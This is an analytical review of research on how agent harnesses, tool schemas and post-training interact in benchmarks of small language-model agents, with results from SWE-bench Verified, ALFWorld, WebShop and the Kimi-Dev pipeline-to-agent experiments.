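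NVIDIA trained the model on 293 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of bug-fixing tasks with runnable tests, and kept SWE-bench Verified for evaluation. Training made one pass through these tasks, with four tasks per step and 16 attempts per task. That comes to about 73 steps and 4,700 attempts in each harness, a small amount of training by current standards.

### Scores before and after

The first three columns of numbers below are for SWE-bench Verified. The last two give the average share of successful attempts on the training tasks.

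| Harness | Before | After training in that harness | Gain | First ten training steps | Last ten training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 | 9.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 | 28.8% | 67.0% |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 | 61.6% | 76.2% |

The original checkpoint solved 173 of the 500 issues when run in Qwen Code and 19 when run in Codex, a gap of 30.8 percentage points. After separate training in each harness, the model solved 176 and 132, and the gap fell to 8.8 points. Training removed 71% of the original gap, so most of it reflected the model's unfamiliarity with Codex. Testing only the original checkpoint would have made Codex look like a much worse harness than it is.

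That share depends on which harness Codex is compared with. Against Claude Code, the gap falls by 68%, from 26.0 points to 8.2. Against Pi, which finished with the highest score, it falls by 54%, from 30.4 points to 14.0. Training did not narrow the gaps among the other three harnesses, which started within 4.8 points of each other and finished within 5.8, with Pi overtaking Qwen Code. The experiment shows one very large familiarity effect, but an effect of that size should not be expected between every pair of harnesses.

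Some of the smaller differences may be chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Each set-up's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was typically around 1.5. NVIDIA does not state how many runs lie behind each score. If each score comes from a single run with that much noise, the standard deviation is about 2 points for the difference between two scores and about 3 for the fall in the gap, which combines four scores. The 22-point fall would then be far too large to be noise. Qwen Code's gain of 0.6 could easily be noise, and the gains in Claude Code and Pi are probably real but of uncertain size. NVIDIA also shows only one training run for each harness, and a second might have turned out differently.

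### What the model learned in Codex

NVIDIA's researchers think Codex gained most because its tool schemas were unfamiliar to Qwen. They also mention how Codex handles context and submits patches, which Qwen hadn't been trained on either. This explanation fits the evidence that many models write OpenAI-style patches badly. But the researchers did not publish counts of rejected tool calls before and after training, which would test it directly.

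A fault in the software connecting the model to the harness could also produce a very low score. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn because the program that parsed the model's tool calls was incompatible. Codex can't have been completely broken for Qwen, since some attempts succeeded from the start, but it may have had a milder fault. In that case, training taught the model to work around a fault that an engineer could have repaired. Either way, the 3.8% score is very weak evidence about the quality of Codex's design.

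Most of the 22.6-point gain in Codex was probably specific to that harness rather than general programming skill. Training on the same 293 tasks added only 0.6 to 6.2 points in the other harnesses, where general skill should have helped as well. Testing the Codex-trained copy in Qwen Code would show how much of the gain carries over, but NVIDIA reports each trained copy only in the harness it was trained in.

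Claude Code's training reward rose by 38 points, nearly as much as Codex's 45, but Claude Code's benchmark score rose by only 4.8. At the start, Claude Code was 33 points behind Qwen Code on the training tasks but only 5 behind on the benchmark. NVIDIA does not explain why the training and benchmark results differ so much. The first and last ten training steps each covered only about 40 tasks, and the tasks were different, so differences in difficulty may account for some of the mismatch. The size of the gap between harnesses may also depend on the tasks, not only on the model.

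### The "base" checkpoint had already been post-trained

NVIDIA's researchers call their starting point a base checkpoint, but they used Qwen3.5-4B, which Qwen describes on its model card as "the post-trained model". Qwen publishes the "pre-trained only" weights separately, as Qwen3.5-4B-Base. On the post-trained model's card, Qwen also advertises reinforcement learning across a vast number of agent environments. In its launch post, *Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud attributes most of the improvement in post-training over the previous generation to scaling up reinforcement learning tasks and environments.

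So the 30.8-point gap in the "before" column is for a model that already had a good deal of agent training. Some of the gap presumably comes from which harnesses Qwen trained it in, but Qwen does not name them. The best clue is in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, which lists six harnesses that supplied agent runs for a related model. They include Claude Code and Qwen Code but not Codex or Pi.

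If Qwen3.5-4B had a similar mixture, exposure to the exact harness can't be the whole explanation, because the model did about as well in Pi as in Qwen Code from the start. Pi's four plain tools resemble those in most coding harnesses, so a model trained elsewhere could probably use them straight away. Codex has more requirements of its own. This is a guess based on a sister model's training data, but it would explain why the model lost 30 points in one unfamiliar harness, Codex, and almost none in another, Pi.

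All four copies were trained on the same 293 tasks from NVIDIA, but the earlier post-training may have given the model far more practice relevant to Qwen Code than to Codex. The remaining 8.8-point gap could therefore partly reflect unfamiliarity with Codex, and longer training might shrink it further. The model probably has room to improve, since *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on about 6,000 examples raised the larger Qwen3.5-9B from 41.8% to 56.4% on the same benchmark. But nobody has run the longer Codex training, and Codex may suit a model of this size less well.

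The launch post also shows how easily the effects of checkpoint and configuration can be confused. For the largest Qwen3.5 model, Alibaba Cloud reports 43.3% for the base weights on a test labelled "SWE-agentless", which apparently uses a fixed pipeline like Agentless. It reports 76.4% for the post-trained weights on SWE-bench Verified, listed under coding agents. The 33-point difference does not isolate the effect of autonomy, because the weights changed along with the configuration and the two tests may not use the same issues.

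### Similar experiments with other models

Du and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They trained a separate copy in each of three harnesses, using the same 2,699 tasks for three epochs. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. The weakest harness again gained the most, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 6.8 points to 3.8. This matches the direction of NVIDIA's result, but a 3-point change could be noise, and the scores after training are each run's peak on the benchmark, which inflates them slightly.

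Du and colleagues also found that, once trained in OpenHands, the model reread a file after editing it in 98% of attempts, up from 74%. It examined 6.9 files before its first edit, up from 3.5, and the average attempt grew from 47 turns to 83. Training in Claude Code, with the same tasks and starting weights, lengthened attempts much less. Some of what the model learned was therefore a way of working that depended on the harness, and a pipeline would leave most of it unused.

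The main contrary evidence comes from Le and colleagues, who trained versions of the older Qwen3-8B on recorded runs from four harnesses and then tested every version in all four. Reinforcement learning added less than one point on average, while the average scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 7.1 points. The harness also had a much larger effect than training on how often the model searched, edited and ran tests. These results suggest that differences between harnesses are hard to remove by training.

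However, training in that experiment raised the model's average score across the four harnesses only from 5.6% to 6.5% at best. The model learned from a fixed set of old attempts, whereas NVIDIA's model kept generating new ones as it improved. Each version also trained on all four harnesses at once, so none could specialise. The experiment shows that weak training across several harnesses leaves the gaps between them in place, but stronger training in one harness could still close them.

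Model size also matters. A model with 4 billion parameters may need training to use an unusual tool that a larger one could learn from the instructions alone. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports good transfer across six families of harness, including Codex and Pi. A gap of 30 points is probably near the largest that unfamiliarity would cause in a current model.

### From harnesses to pipelines

All four of NVIDIA's harnesses are autonomous, so the experiment's 22 points are not an estimate of the bias against a bounded system. That bias could well be smaller, because a model that does poorly with Codex's tools might easily handle the plain-text requests of a pipeline like Agentless. However, the model would also have fewer chances to recover from a mistake in such a pipeline.

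The experiment shows that a small amount of training can overturn a comparison of this kind. Training on about 4,700 attempts at 293 tasks removed most of a 30-point gap between two systems that ran identical weights. A team comparing an agent with a pipeline could realistically train a 4-billion-parameter model for each on that scale and see whether its own gap remained.

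## Harness and training varied together in a household-task simulator

NVIDIA tested each trained copy of its model only in the harness where that copy had trained. A fixed-model comparison usually takes a model that trained in one set-up and tests it in another. Kim, Choi and colleagues did this in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (June 2026). They trained small models in a bare harness, moved them into richer ones, and compared them with models trained in the richer harnesses from the start.

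### The games, the harnesses and the tools

ALFWorld is a text simulator of household chores. In each game, the model gets a goal, such as putting a clean mug on a shelf, and calls tools to walk around, open containers, and pick up, wash, heat or cool objects. ALFWorld has six types of game. In a Look game, the model has to switch on a lamp while holding a particular object. In a Pick 2 game, it has to put two objects of the same kind in one place.

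In all three harnesses, the model sees its goal, its location and the latest observation at each step, then calls one of 13 tools. The bare harness gives a one-line description of each tool and little else. The list harness adds the names of the tools that are valid at that step. The rich harness includes that list, a line stating what the model is carrying, and longer tool descriptions with the preconditions for each action. Its description of the lamp tool also explains how to finish a Look game.

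Kim and colleagues also wrote three tool schemas. Walking to the countertop takes one call in each:

```
Original:  Go(receptacle="countertop 1")
Renamed:   NavigateTo(destination="countertop 1")
Merged:    ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="countertop 1")
```

The renamed schema keeps the 13 tools but changes their names and some of their parameters. The merged schema combines the 13 tools into five, most of which take the specific action as a parameter. All training used the original schema.

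The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which date from 2024. Kim and colleagues trained each with GRPO, the method NVIDIA used, and separately with GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization). GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. GiGPO adds a second term that depends on the step:

advantage at step t = A + ω × (R_t − μ) / σ

A is the advantage of the whole attempt, and R_t is the reward that followed step t, discounted for delay. The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from other steps that began in the same situation, and ω sets the weight of the second term. An action that led quickly to a win therefore gets more credit than one that led to a win after a detour. Each run had 500 training steps, with 16 games per step and eight attempts per game, for a total of 64,000 attempts. This is over 13 times as many as NVIDIA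 used in each harness.

Before any training, richer harnesses helped every model. The 7B model won 7.4% of games in the bare harness, 16.1% with the list and 29.0% in the rich harness. GPT-5 Mini, which Kim and colleagues tested but did not train, won 28.1%, 31.0% and 68.3% in the same three setups.

### A harness added after training

The table gives the percentage of games won with the original tool schema.

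| Model and method | Trained bare, tested bare | Trained bare, tested with list | Trained and tested with list | Trained bare, tested rich | Trained and tested rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 56.0 | 57.5 | 61.7 | 59.6 | 69.7 |
| 3B, GiGPO | 65.6 | 69.3 | 83.2 | 67.6 | 82.1 |
| 7B, GRPO | 55.6 | 55.5 | 76.2 | 55.4 | 77.9 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 81.0 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 82.2 | 86.9 |

Training with the richer harness in place beat adding it afterwards in all eight comparisons, by about 12 points on average. The difference was largest for the 7B model under GRPO, at 20.7 points for the list harness and 22.5 for the rich one. Under GiGPO, the differences for the same model were only 3.4 and 4.7 points.

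The 7B model under GRPO shows the confound clearly. The untrained model scores 21.6 points higher in the rich harness than in the bare one. After training in the bare harness, the model scores 0.2 points lower in the rich harness, so the usual test, which runs the same trained model in both harnesses, would show no benefit from the rich one. When each harness runs a model trained in it, the rich harness leads by 22.3 points.

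Kim and colleagues average their results over three random seeds, but the results vary suspiciously little between seeds. For the 7B model trained with GiGPO in the bare harness, the overall score did not vary to one decimal place. The researchers probably used the seeds to repeat the evaluation of one trained model, not the training. If so, each figure comes from a single training run, and a second run could change the gaps by several points.

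The results by game type suggest why adding a richer harness after training helped so little. The 7B model won 18.3% of Look games before training, but none after GRPO training in the bare harness. It still won none when Kim and colleagues added the rich harness, which explains how to use the lamp. The copy trained in the rich harness won 86.0%. Look games make up about a ninth of the test set, so they account for over 40% of the 22.5-point gap. Similarly, the 3B model trained with GiGPO in the bare harness won no Pick 2 games, with or without a richer harness added after training, while the copies trained in either richer harness won more than 60%. Pick 2 games account for about two thirds of the 3B model's gap.

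So much of the loss came from skills that the model had never learned, or had lost, in the bare harness. The extra information in a richer harness probably produced the few early wins that GRPO needs before it can learn anything. (The pattern has exceptions. On Look games, the 3B model trained with GiGPO did much better with a late list, at 95.7%, than with one present throughout, at 63.4%.)

A richer harness may therefore help partly by improving what the model learns during training. Testing models trained in the rich harness in the bare one would show how much. If they did well, the extra information would have been needed mainly during training. Kim and colleagues ran only the reverse test, moving models trained in the bare harness to the rich one.

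They also conclude that the smaller model needs a harness for post-training to work at all, but this holds only for some narrower training sets. The 3B model rose from 1.3% to 56.0% in the bare harness when training covered every type of game. When training covered only the games that involve cleaning, heating or cooling, it learned nothing in the bare harness but reached 69.7% across all types in the rich harness. Small models often need help like this to get started. In *ModHarness-RL*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.5B model supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning in ALFWorld.

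### A short adaptation

If training in the wrong harness is the problem, some further training in the right one should help. Kim and colleagues took the 3B models trained in the bare harness and trained them in each richer harness for another 100 steps, 20% of the original number.

With GiGPO, the score in the list harness rose from 69.3% to 71.5%, still 11.7 points below the model that had trained there throughout. In the rich harness it rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, leaving a gap of 6.2 points. With GRPO, the remaining gaps were 3.5 and 6.4 points. The adapted models had trained for 600 steps in total, compared with 500 for the models that had trained in one harness throughout, so a shortage of total training does not explain the gaps.

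NVIDIA's 4B model closed most of a 30-point gap in about 4,700 attempts, whereas 12,800 attempts in ALFWorld closed only between a sixth and just over half of each gap. This difference makes sense if the models needed to learn different things. In other harnesses, NVIDIA's model could already fix about a third of the bugs, and it mostly needed to learn how to work in Codex. The ALFWorld models already knew the tool calls, which had not changed, but some could not play certain types of game.

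Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, separated these two kinds of learning in an experiment with Qwen3-4B. One of their benchmarks consists of requests that take several rounds of function calls, and the model can make the calls through any of three harnesses with different formats. In the harness that uses native tool calls, the untrained model scored 44.6%. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned it in three ways:

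- On a stronger model's successful runs in the other two harnesses, which demonstrate how to solve the tasks but use the wrong format. The score fell to 8.5%.
- On "rehearsal" runs in the native harness, where the instructions spelled out the operations and the model only had to carry them out. The score was 32.5%.
- On both together. The score was 58.8%, slightly more than the 55.2% from ordinary training in the native harness.

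The 8.5% score therefore greatly understated the model's skill, which it could use once it had practised the format. A small amount of adaptation to a new configuration could help such a model a lot, and more than it would help a model that had never learned the task.

### New names for the same tools

Kim and colleagues also left the harness alone and changed the tool schema after training. The table shows the 7B model's scores.

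| Training | Harness | Original schema | Renamed schema | Merged schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bare | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| None | List | 16.1 | 30.3 | 26.6 |
| None | Rich | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | Bare | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GRPO | List | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| GRPO | Rich | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO | Bare | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| GiGPO | List | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| GiGPO | Rich | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

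New names alone did little harm to this model, but the merged schema did much more. After GRPO training in the bare harness, the model scored 2.7% with the merged schema, compared with 13.5% for the untrained model. The untrained model did better with the merged schema than with the original in all three harnesses, so the merged schema is not harder in itself, and training had made the model worse at using it.

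With GiGPO, performance fell from the original schema to the merged one by 17.3 points in the rich harness, 45.2 in the list harness and 47.8 in the bare one. Kim and colleagues conclude that training with an informative harness makes a model more robust to schema changes. The drop was largest in the bare harness under both methods, but more information did not always mean a smaller drop, since with GRPO performance fell less in the list harness than in the rich one.

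Most of the damage under GiGPO came from malformed calls. In the bare harness, 81.2% of the model's calls returned "Invalid tool format", compared with 75.1% in the list harness. The model wrote calls such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`, `navigate_to("countertop 1")` and `goto_dresser()`, which fit neither the old schema nor the new one. After training in the rich harness, 95.7% of its calls had a valid form, although about a third of those were impossible at that point in the game. Perhaps the longer descriptions had taught the model to use its tool definitions, while the other copies relied on memory.

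These models did not recover after a few bad calls, though a model that read its error messages should have. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) offers a possible reason. It found that publicly released agents trained with reinforcement learning in ALFWorld mostly ignore reports that an action has failed.

Kim and colleagues repeated the schema test in WebShop, a simulated online store where the model must buy a product that fits a request. The original schema has a search tool and a general click tool, and the new one splits clicking into five tools, such as one for choosing a product option. Both harnesses list the available actions, and the richer one also shows which options the model has already selected. When the 3B model was trained with GiGPO, changing the schema lowered its success rate from 54.7% to 33.5% in the plainer harness, but only from 65.3% to 61.9%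 in the richer one. Its average number of turns in the plainer harness rose from 5.0 to 10.6. With GRPO, the richer harness led by only about 5 points under the new schema. The WebShop results therefore support the finding about changed tools, but the experiment did not test adding a harness late.

The collapse to 2.7% may be unusual for reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in one harness for a set of medical-records tasks, and its score there rose from 36.1% to 59.8%. Its scores in two other harnesses barely changed, staying at about 5% and 25%, and its score in a third rose from 50.1% to 57.2%. Training did no harm in the other harnesses, but it raised the score in the training harness by 17 to 24 points more than in each of them.

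Supervised fine-tuning did much more damage. On the function-calling tasks, training on runs from the native harness cut the score in a harness with a different format from 33.5% to 0.1%. Training on runs from several harnesses at once largely prevented such collapses. Part of the damage may come from training the model to predict the harness's text as well as the model's replies, which NVIDIA's recipe does not do.

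### From a late harness to a late pipeline

Putting an agent-trained model into a pipeline resembles adding a harness after training, because in both cases the model is trained on one kind of prompt and tested on another. The late harness did worse than it could have in all eight of Kim and colleagues' comparisons, which is a reason to suspect that fixed-model tests also underrate pipelines. But the loss ranged from 3 to 22 points within a single simulator, depending mostly on the model and the training method, so these results don't provide a usable estimate of how much pipelines are underrated.

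The resemblance is also partial. All three harnesses are agent loops in which the model picks every action, so Kim and colleagues did not test a bounded configuration. The models were small and already old, and a larger one might make better use of instructions it had not seen in training.

The richer harnesses also provide information that is unusually useful in ALFWorld. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* reports that a fixed search order can solve the games with one observed fact about each place, and that the list of possible actions trained agents often receive reveals that fact. Kim and colleagues list only the names of the valid tools, which reveals less. If a fixed routine can win these games, ALFWorld would be a good environment for training and testing a bounded system alongside an agent.

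The most important difference is that a richer harness gives the model more to work with, while a pipeline takes choices away. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, provide a way to keep these effects apart. They write a model's result in a harness as

result = ceiling − mismatch

The ceiling is the best result any model could get in that harness, and the mismatch is how far this model falls short of it because of poor decisions. The measure of the result also includes a penalty for departing from a reference model's behaviour. Training in a harness can reduce the mismatch but cannot raise the ceiling.

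Mu and colleagues calculated the ceiling and the mismatch exactly for Qwen3.5-2B on simple web-page tasks. When they reversed the order of the fields in the model's input, the best decisions stayed the same, but the trained model's success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%, entirely because of mismatch. In another test, letting the model make two clicks in one decision raised the ceiling slightly but raised the mismatch by about ten times as much, and the trained model did worse. After further training with the two-click option, the model beat a copy that had received the same amount of extra training without that option.

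The next comparison covered nine harness changes that had lowered a trained model's result but left room for improvement. After further training, the model beat its original result in all seven cases where the new harness had a higher ceiling, and gained nothing in the two where the ceiling was lower.

Extra information should not lower the best score a model can reach, so Kim and colleagues' late harnesses lost points through a mismatch with the model's training. An agent-trained model in a pipeline could lose points both through mismatch and because the pipeline limits the best score it can reach. Training the model for the pipeline would recover some of the points lost to mismatch. But if the fixed steps rule out something the task requires, such as returning to an earlier file after a failed test, training cannot recover the points lost to that restriction.

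## Kimi-Dev: a model trained for a fixed pipeline and then adapted to an agent

The training experiments described so far all took place inside agent harnesses, but Kimi-Dev, Moonshot AI's 72-billion-parameter bug-fixing model, was first trained for a bounded pipeline. The company's *Introducing Kimi-Dev* (2025) presented no agent version. Yang and colleagues later fine-tuned the model to work as an autonomous agent, and repeated the fine-tuning from earlier checkpoints to find out which parts of the pipeline training had helped.

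### The pipeline

Kimi-Dev's pipeline is a simplified, two-step version of Agentless. In the first step, the model gets the issue and the repository's file tree and lists up to five files to edit. In the second, the program gives it the full text of those files, and the model reasons at length before writing search-and-replace edits. The model also follows the same two steps in a second role, writing tests that should reproduce the bug.

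For each issue, the program can collect up to 40 patches and 40 tests. It discards tests that don't fail on the original code, runs every patch against every remaining test file, and gives each patch a score:

score = (failing tests the patch fixes ÷ all failing tests) + (passing tests that still pass ÷ all passing tests)

A patch that fixes 30 of 40 failing tests and preserves 95 of 100 passing ones scores 0.75 + 0.95 = 1.70. The program submits the patch with the highest score. As in Agentless, the program never passes the test results to the model.

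### How Moonshot trained the model

Training began with Qwen2.5-72B-Base, a general pretrained model. The first stage was mid-training on about 150 billion tokens, mostly derived from code changes on GitHub:

| Material | Tokens (billions) | Weight in training | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished code changes, in the pipeline's format | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Developers' commits in order, with their messages | 20 | 1 | 20 |
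| Synthetic reasoning about which files to edit | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Simulated agent runs | 10 | 4 | 40 |

To make the simulated runs, Yang and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned Qwen model tools for opening and searching files and recorded how it looked for the code to change. They then rewrote real commits as a series of editing actions, with the commit messages as the agent's reasoning. They also added steps where the agent opens the wrong file and notes that the file needs no change.

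Over a quarter of the mid-training tokens therefore imitated an agent at work, and every later checkpoint was built on that training. Since no checkpoint after the base was trained purely on the pipeline, pipeline training can't fully explain how well Kimi-Dev later learned to be an agent. The simulated agent practice was limited, though, because the model never ran any code during it and the tools differed from those of the agent harness that Yang and colleagues used afterwards.

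The second stage was supervised fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning that another model, DeepSeek R1, wrote while playing both of the pipeline's roles. The third was reinforcement learning on the editing step alone, because the model was already good at finding files. Each attempt was a single response. The reward was 1 for a patch that passed all the real tests or a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the corrected code, and 0 otherwise.

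Yang and colleagues sampled ten attempts at each of 1,024 problems. They initially left out problems that the model had failed all 16 times it tried them, and brought some back as the model improved. The reward had no separate term for format, but a patch that the program couldn't apply failed the tests, so this stage still trained the model to write in the pipeline's format.

### Level on one attempt, far apart on forty

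The finished model solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified in the pipeline with one patch and one test per issue, and 60.4% with 40 of each, which was then the best result for any pipeline. Using three patches and three tests worked better than taking a majority vote among 40 patches, so running the tests helped a great deal.

To turn the finished model into an agent, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,016 recorded runs from SWE-smith, a public collection built on artificially created bugs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced the runs in SWE-agent, a harness that provides a shell and a file editor. The suggested steps in SWE-agent's prompt are to explore the code, reproduce the bug, edit, rerun the test and check edge cases, but the model can skip or repeat any of them. The adapted model could take up to 100 turns, and it solved 48.6% of the issues on its first attempt.

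The pipeline's 48.0% and the agent's 48.6% both measure a single attempt, with no selection among patches. The difference is three issues out of 500, far less than the usual variation between runs, so there was no measurable difference between the bounded and autonomous systems on single attempts. When the pipeline could choose among 40 patches, it scored 11.8 points higher than the agent did with one attempt, but Yang and colleagues didn't give the agent 40 attempts and a way to choose among them.

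Each system ran on weights trained for it, which isn't possible in a fixed-model comparison. But far more of the training was aimed at the pipeline than at the agent. The pipeline's weights came from 150 billion tokens of mid-training and a long course of reinforcement learning, most of it aimed at the pipeline. The agent's weights had all of that training, plus a small amount of fine-tuning on another model's runs.

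### Ten agent attempts and thirty pipeline attempts

Yang and colleagues nevertheless see more potential in the agent, based on pass@k, the share of issues that a system solves at least once in k attempts. Both systems solved about 48% of issues with one attempt. The agent reached 74.0% with 10 attempts, while the pipeline reached 73.8% with 30, so the agent gained more per extra attempt.

These figures show that the adapted model, run as an agent, finds a correct patch in fewer tries than the unadapted model does in the pipeline. Autonomy may not be the reason, because the weights changed along with the configuration. The adapted model was trained on runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model that solves 62.3% of the benchmark in SWE-agent. Some of what it learned might have helped in the pipeline too.

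The order of training could also matter. The pipeline's weights came straight from reinforcement learning, which may make a model's attempts more alike. The agent's weights had a further round of imitation training, which could have made the attempts more varied again. Running the adapted weights 30 times in the pipeline would test both explanations, but Yang and colleagues don't report doing this.

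The two systems also do different amounts of work per attempt. Thirty pipeline attempts take 60 requests to the model, while ten agent attempts can take up to 1,000. But the pipeline's requests contain whole files and call for extended reasoning, so the difference in computation is probably smaller than the difference in requests. Without token counts, it isn't clear which system would solve more issues for the same money.

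Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the correct attempt. Researchers do this with the benchmark's own tests, but a user with a new bug has no such tests. The pipeline solved 73.8% of issues at least once in 30 attempts, but only 60.4% when it had to pick one of 40 patches using tests it had written itself, so it lost at least 13 points by picking the wrong patch. Some of its tests covered only part of the bug. For example, one checked a single place where the correct test checked two. The agent's 74.0% would presumably fall too if it had to pick one attempt.

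One case that Yang and colleagues describe does point to a limit of the pipeline itself. In SymPy, a Python mathematics library, a type of object had accidentally gained an attribute because one of its parent classes lacked a declaration. The issue report mentioned "some parent class" without naming it. In 40 pipeline runs, the model never picked the right file. It usually chose the file that defines the object, which was a sensible guess.

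Yang and colleagues also tried four agents on this issue, each fine-tuned from a different checkpoint. All four wrote a short script to reproduce the bug, and when they reran it after their first fix, the bug was still there. Only the agent that started from the finished Kimi-Dev went on to solve it. It printed the declarations of every parent class, saw which one was missing, and added it.

In the pipeline, the model picks files from the issue text and a list of file names, so it could find this one only by a lucky guess. Mu and colleagues would call that a lower ceiling, which more training can't raise. But the missing information was a program's output, and a pipeline with a fixed test-and-retry step could supply some of that. Freedom to explore wasn't enough by itself, since three of the four agents failed. The researchers chose this single example, so it doesn't show how often the limit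 matters.

### Four checkpoints and eight amounts of agent data

Yang and colleagues compared four checkpoints to find out which stage of the recipe had helped the agent: the base model, the mid-trained model, the supervised model and the final reinforcement-learned model. They tested each in SWE-agent with no fine-tuning, after a single training step, and after fine-tuning on 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,016 runs. Each smaller set of runs was a subset of the larger ones.

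The reinforcement-learned checkpoint did best at nearly every amount of training data. After 100 runs, or 2^23 tokens (about 8 million), it matched the base checkpoint's best score. The base checkpoint needed all 5,016 runs to reach that score, or 1.5 × 2^28 tokens (about 400 million), 48 times as many. Both counts come to about 80,000 tokens per run, more than the 64,000-token limit used in training, so they probably include repeated passes over the same data.

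*daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of mid-training for coding agents, helps estimate how much each stage contributed. Its researchers fine-tuned the base checkpoint on the same SWE-smith runs and got 38.0%. They read the mid-trained checkpoint's score off Yang and colleagues' graph as about 46.0%, and the reinforcement-learned checkpoint's published score is 48.6%. So about 8 of the 10.6 points gained came with mid-training, the stage that included the simulated agent runs. The supervised and reinforcement-learning stages, which trained only the pipeline's steps, added about 2.6 points, which could be mostly noise.

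Those later stages mattered more when agent data were scarce. With no fine-tuning or only a single step, the mid-trained checkpoint did worse than the checkpoints from the supervised and reinforcement-learning stages, and it caught up only after fine-tuning on 200 runs. Its mid-training had included 40 billion tokens of simulated agent work, but with different tools, which evidently didn't prepare it to use SWE-agent immediately.

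Without fine-tuning, the supervised checkpoint beat the reinforcement-learned one. Yang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had overfitted the model to the pipeline's input and output format. This is plausible, because reinforcement learning rewarded the model for ending each response with a search-and-replace block, while SWE-agent does nothing until the model calls a tool. A count of malformed or missing tool calls would test the explanation, but Yang and colleagues don't give one.

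A fixed-model comparison using the finished Kimi-Dev would therefore have been misleading. Run as an agent without adaptation, the model scored below the base checkpoint's best score of about 38%. In the pipeline, the same weights solved 48.0% with one patch. The comparison would have put the pipeline at least 10 points ahead, and a reader might have concluded that autonomy makes a model worse at fixing bugs. Fine-tuning on the agent runs closed the gap. The same confound affects comparisons that use agent-trained models, but here it favoured the bounded system.

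The supervised checkpoint also did much worse when adapted with 200 runs than expected from the rest of its curve. Yang and colleagues think it may have memorised a narrow set of examples. Chance variation in training could have had the same effect, and they don't report repeating the training. A team that had adapted this checkpoint with exactly 200 runs would have badly underestimated it as an agent. Testing several amounts of data helps protect against this mistake.

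### Which skills carried over

Yang and colleagues also examined what the four agents did after fine-tuning on all 5,016 runs. They had another model label each turn with the step it belonged to, and used the labels to check whether an agent's first fix was correct before the agent reran its test. The table counts successes in three runs over the 500 issues, or 1,500 attempts.

| Starting checkpoint | Correct at the first fix | Added by the end of the run | Total | Share of attempts |
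|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 484 | 94 | 578 | 38.5% |
| Reinforcement-learned | 605 | 113 | 718 | 47.9% |

The agent that started from the reinforcement-learned checkpoint had 140 more successes than the one that started from the base, and 121 of them were already correct at the first fix. Most of its gain therefore came from writing a correct patch before seeing any feedback, which is the skill the pipeline's editing step trains. It also got somewhat better at recovering from mistakes. Later steps corrected a net 13% of the attempts that were wrong at the first fix, compared with 9% for the agent that started from the base. Yang and colleagues caution that this second measure is crude because it mixes the agent's skill at revising with its skill at writing tests.

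These counts also give a rough estimate of how much the agent loop helps. The stronger agent would have solved 40.3% of attempts if it had stopped at its first fix, and the rest of the run added 7.5 points, for a total of 47.8%. The finished Kimi-Dev solved 48.0% in the pipeline with a single patch and no feedback. So the agent's first fixes were apparently worse than the pipeline's patches, and the feedback only made up the difference. The two setups used different weights and sampling settings, and an agent that can revise its work has less need to get everything right the first time. Still, the comparison suggests that agentic training may have made the model worse at writing a patch in one go.

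Pipeline training also helped the model make use of longer runs. As the turn limit increased, extra turns stopped helping much after about 50 for the agent that started from the base model, 60 for the mid-trained one and 70 for the supervised one. The agent that started from the reinforcement-learned checkpoint was still improving beyond 70. Yang and colleagues attribute the continued improvement to habits of checking and reconsidering that the model had learned from long single responses.

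*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report from NVIDIA, found a smaller effect in the same direction. A model fine-tuned only on agent runs solved 48.9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in the OpenHands harness. Adding pipeline examples to the training data raised this to 49.9%, and the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts from 62.8% to 65.2%. The one-point gain could easily be noise, but the researchers still used about three pipeline examples for every agent run in the final mixture.

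Training on a pipeline's separate steps can therefore make a model a better agent. But the model still has to learn the agent's format, and until it does, its score may not reflect most of that skill. For Kimi-Dev, training on 100 recorded runs was enough to make much of the skill measurable. That is much less training than the model had already received, but without it, a comparison between the agent and the pipeline would be misleading.

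### With better agent data, the advantage disappeared

The SWE-smith runs are a small and fairly weak training set. *daVinci-Dev* collected a better one by running another model, GLM-4.6, in SWE-agent on tasks built from real code changes. It kept about 18,500 successful runs, which contain over six times as many tokens as the SWE-smith set. It then fine-tuned both Qwen2.5-72B-Base and the finished Kimi-Dev on these runs and tested them in SWE-agent.

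| Fine-tuning data | From the base | From Kimi-Dev | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith runs | 38.0% | 48.6% | 10.6 |
| *daVinci-Dev*'s runs | 56.6% | 56.2% | −0.4 |

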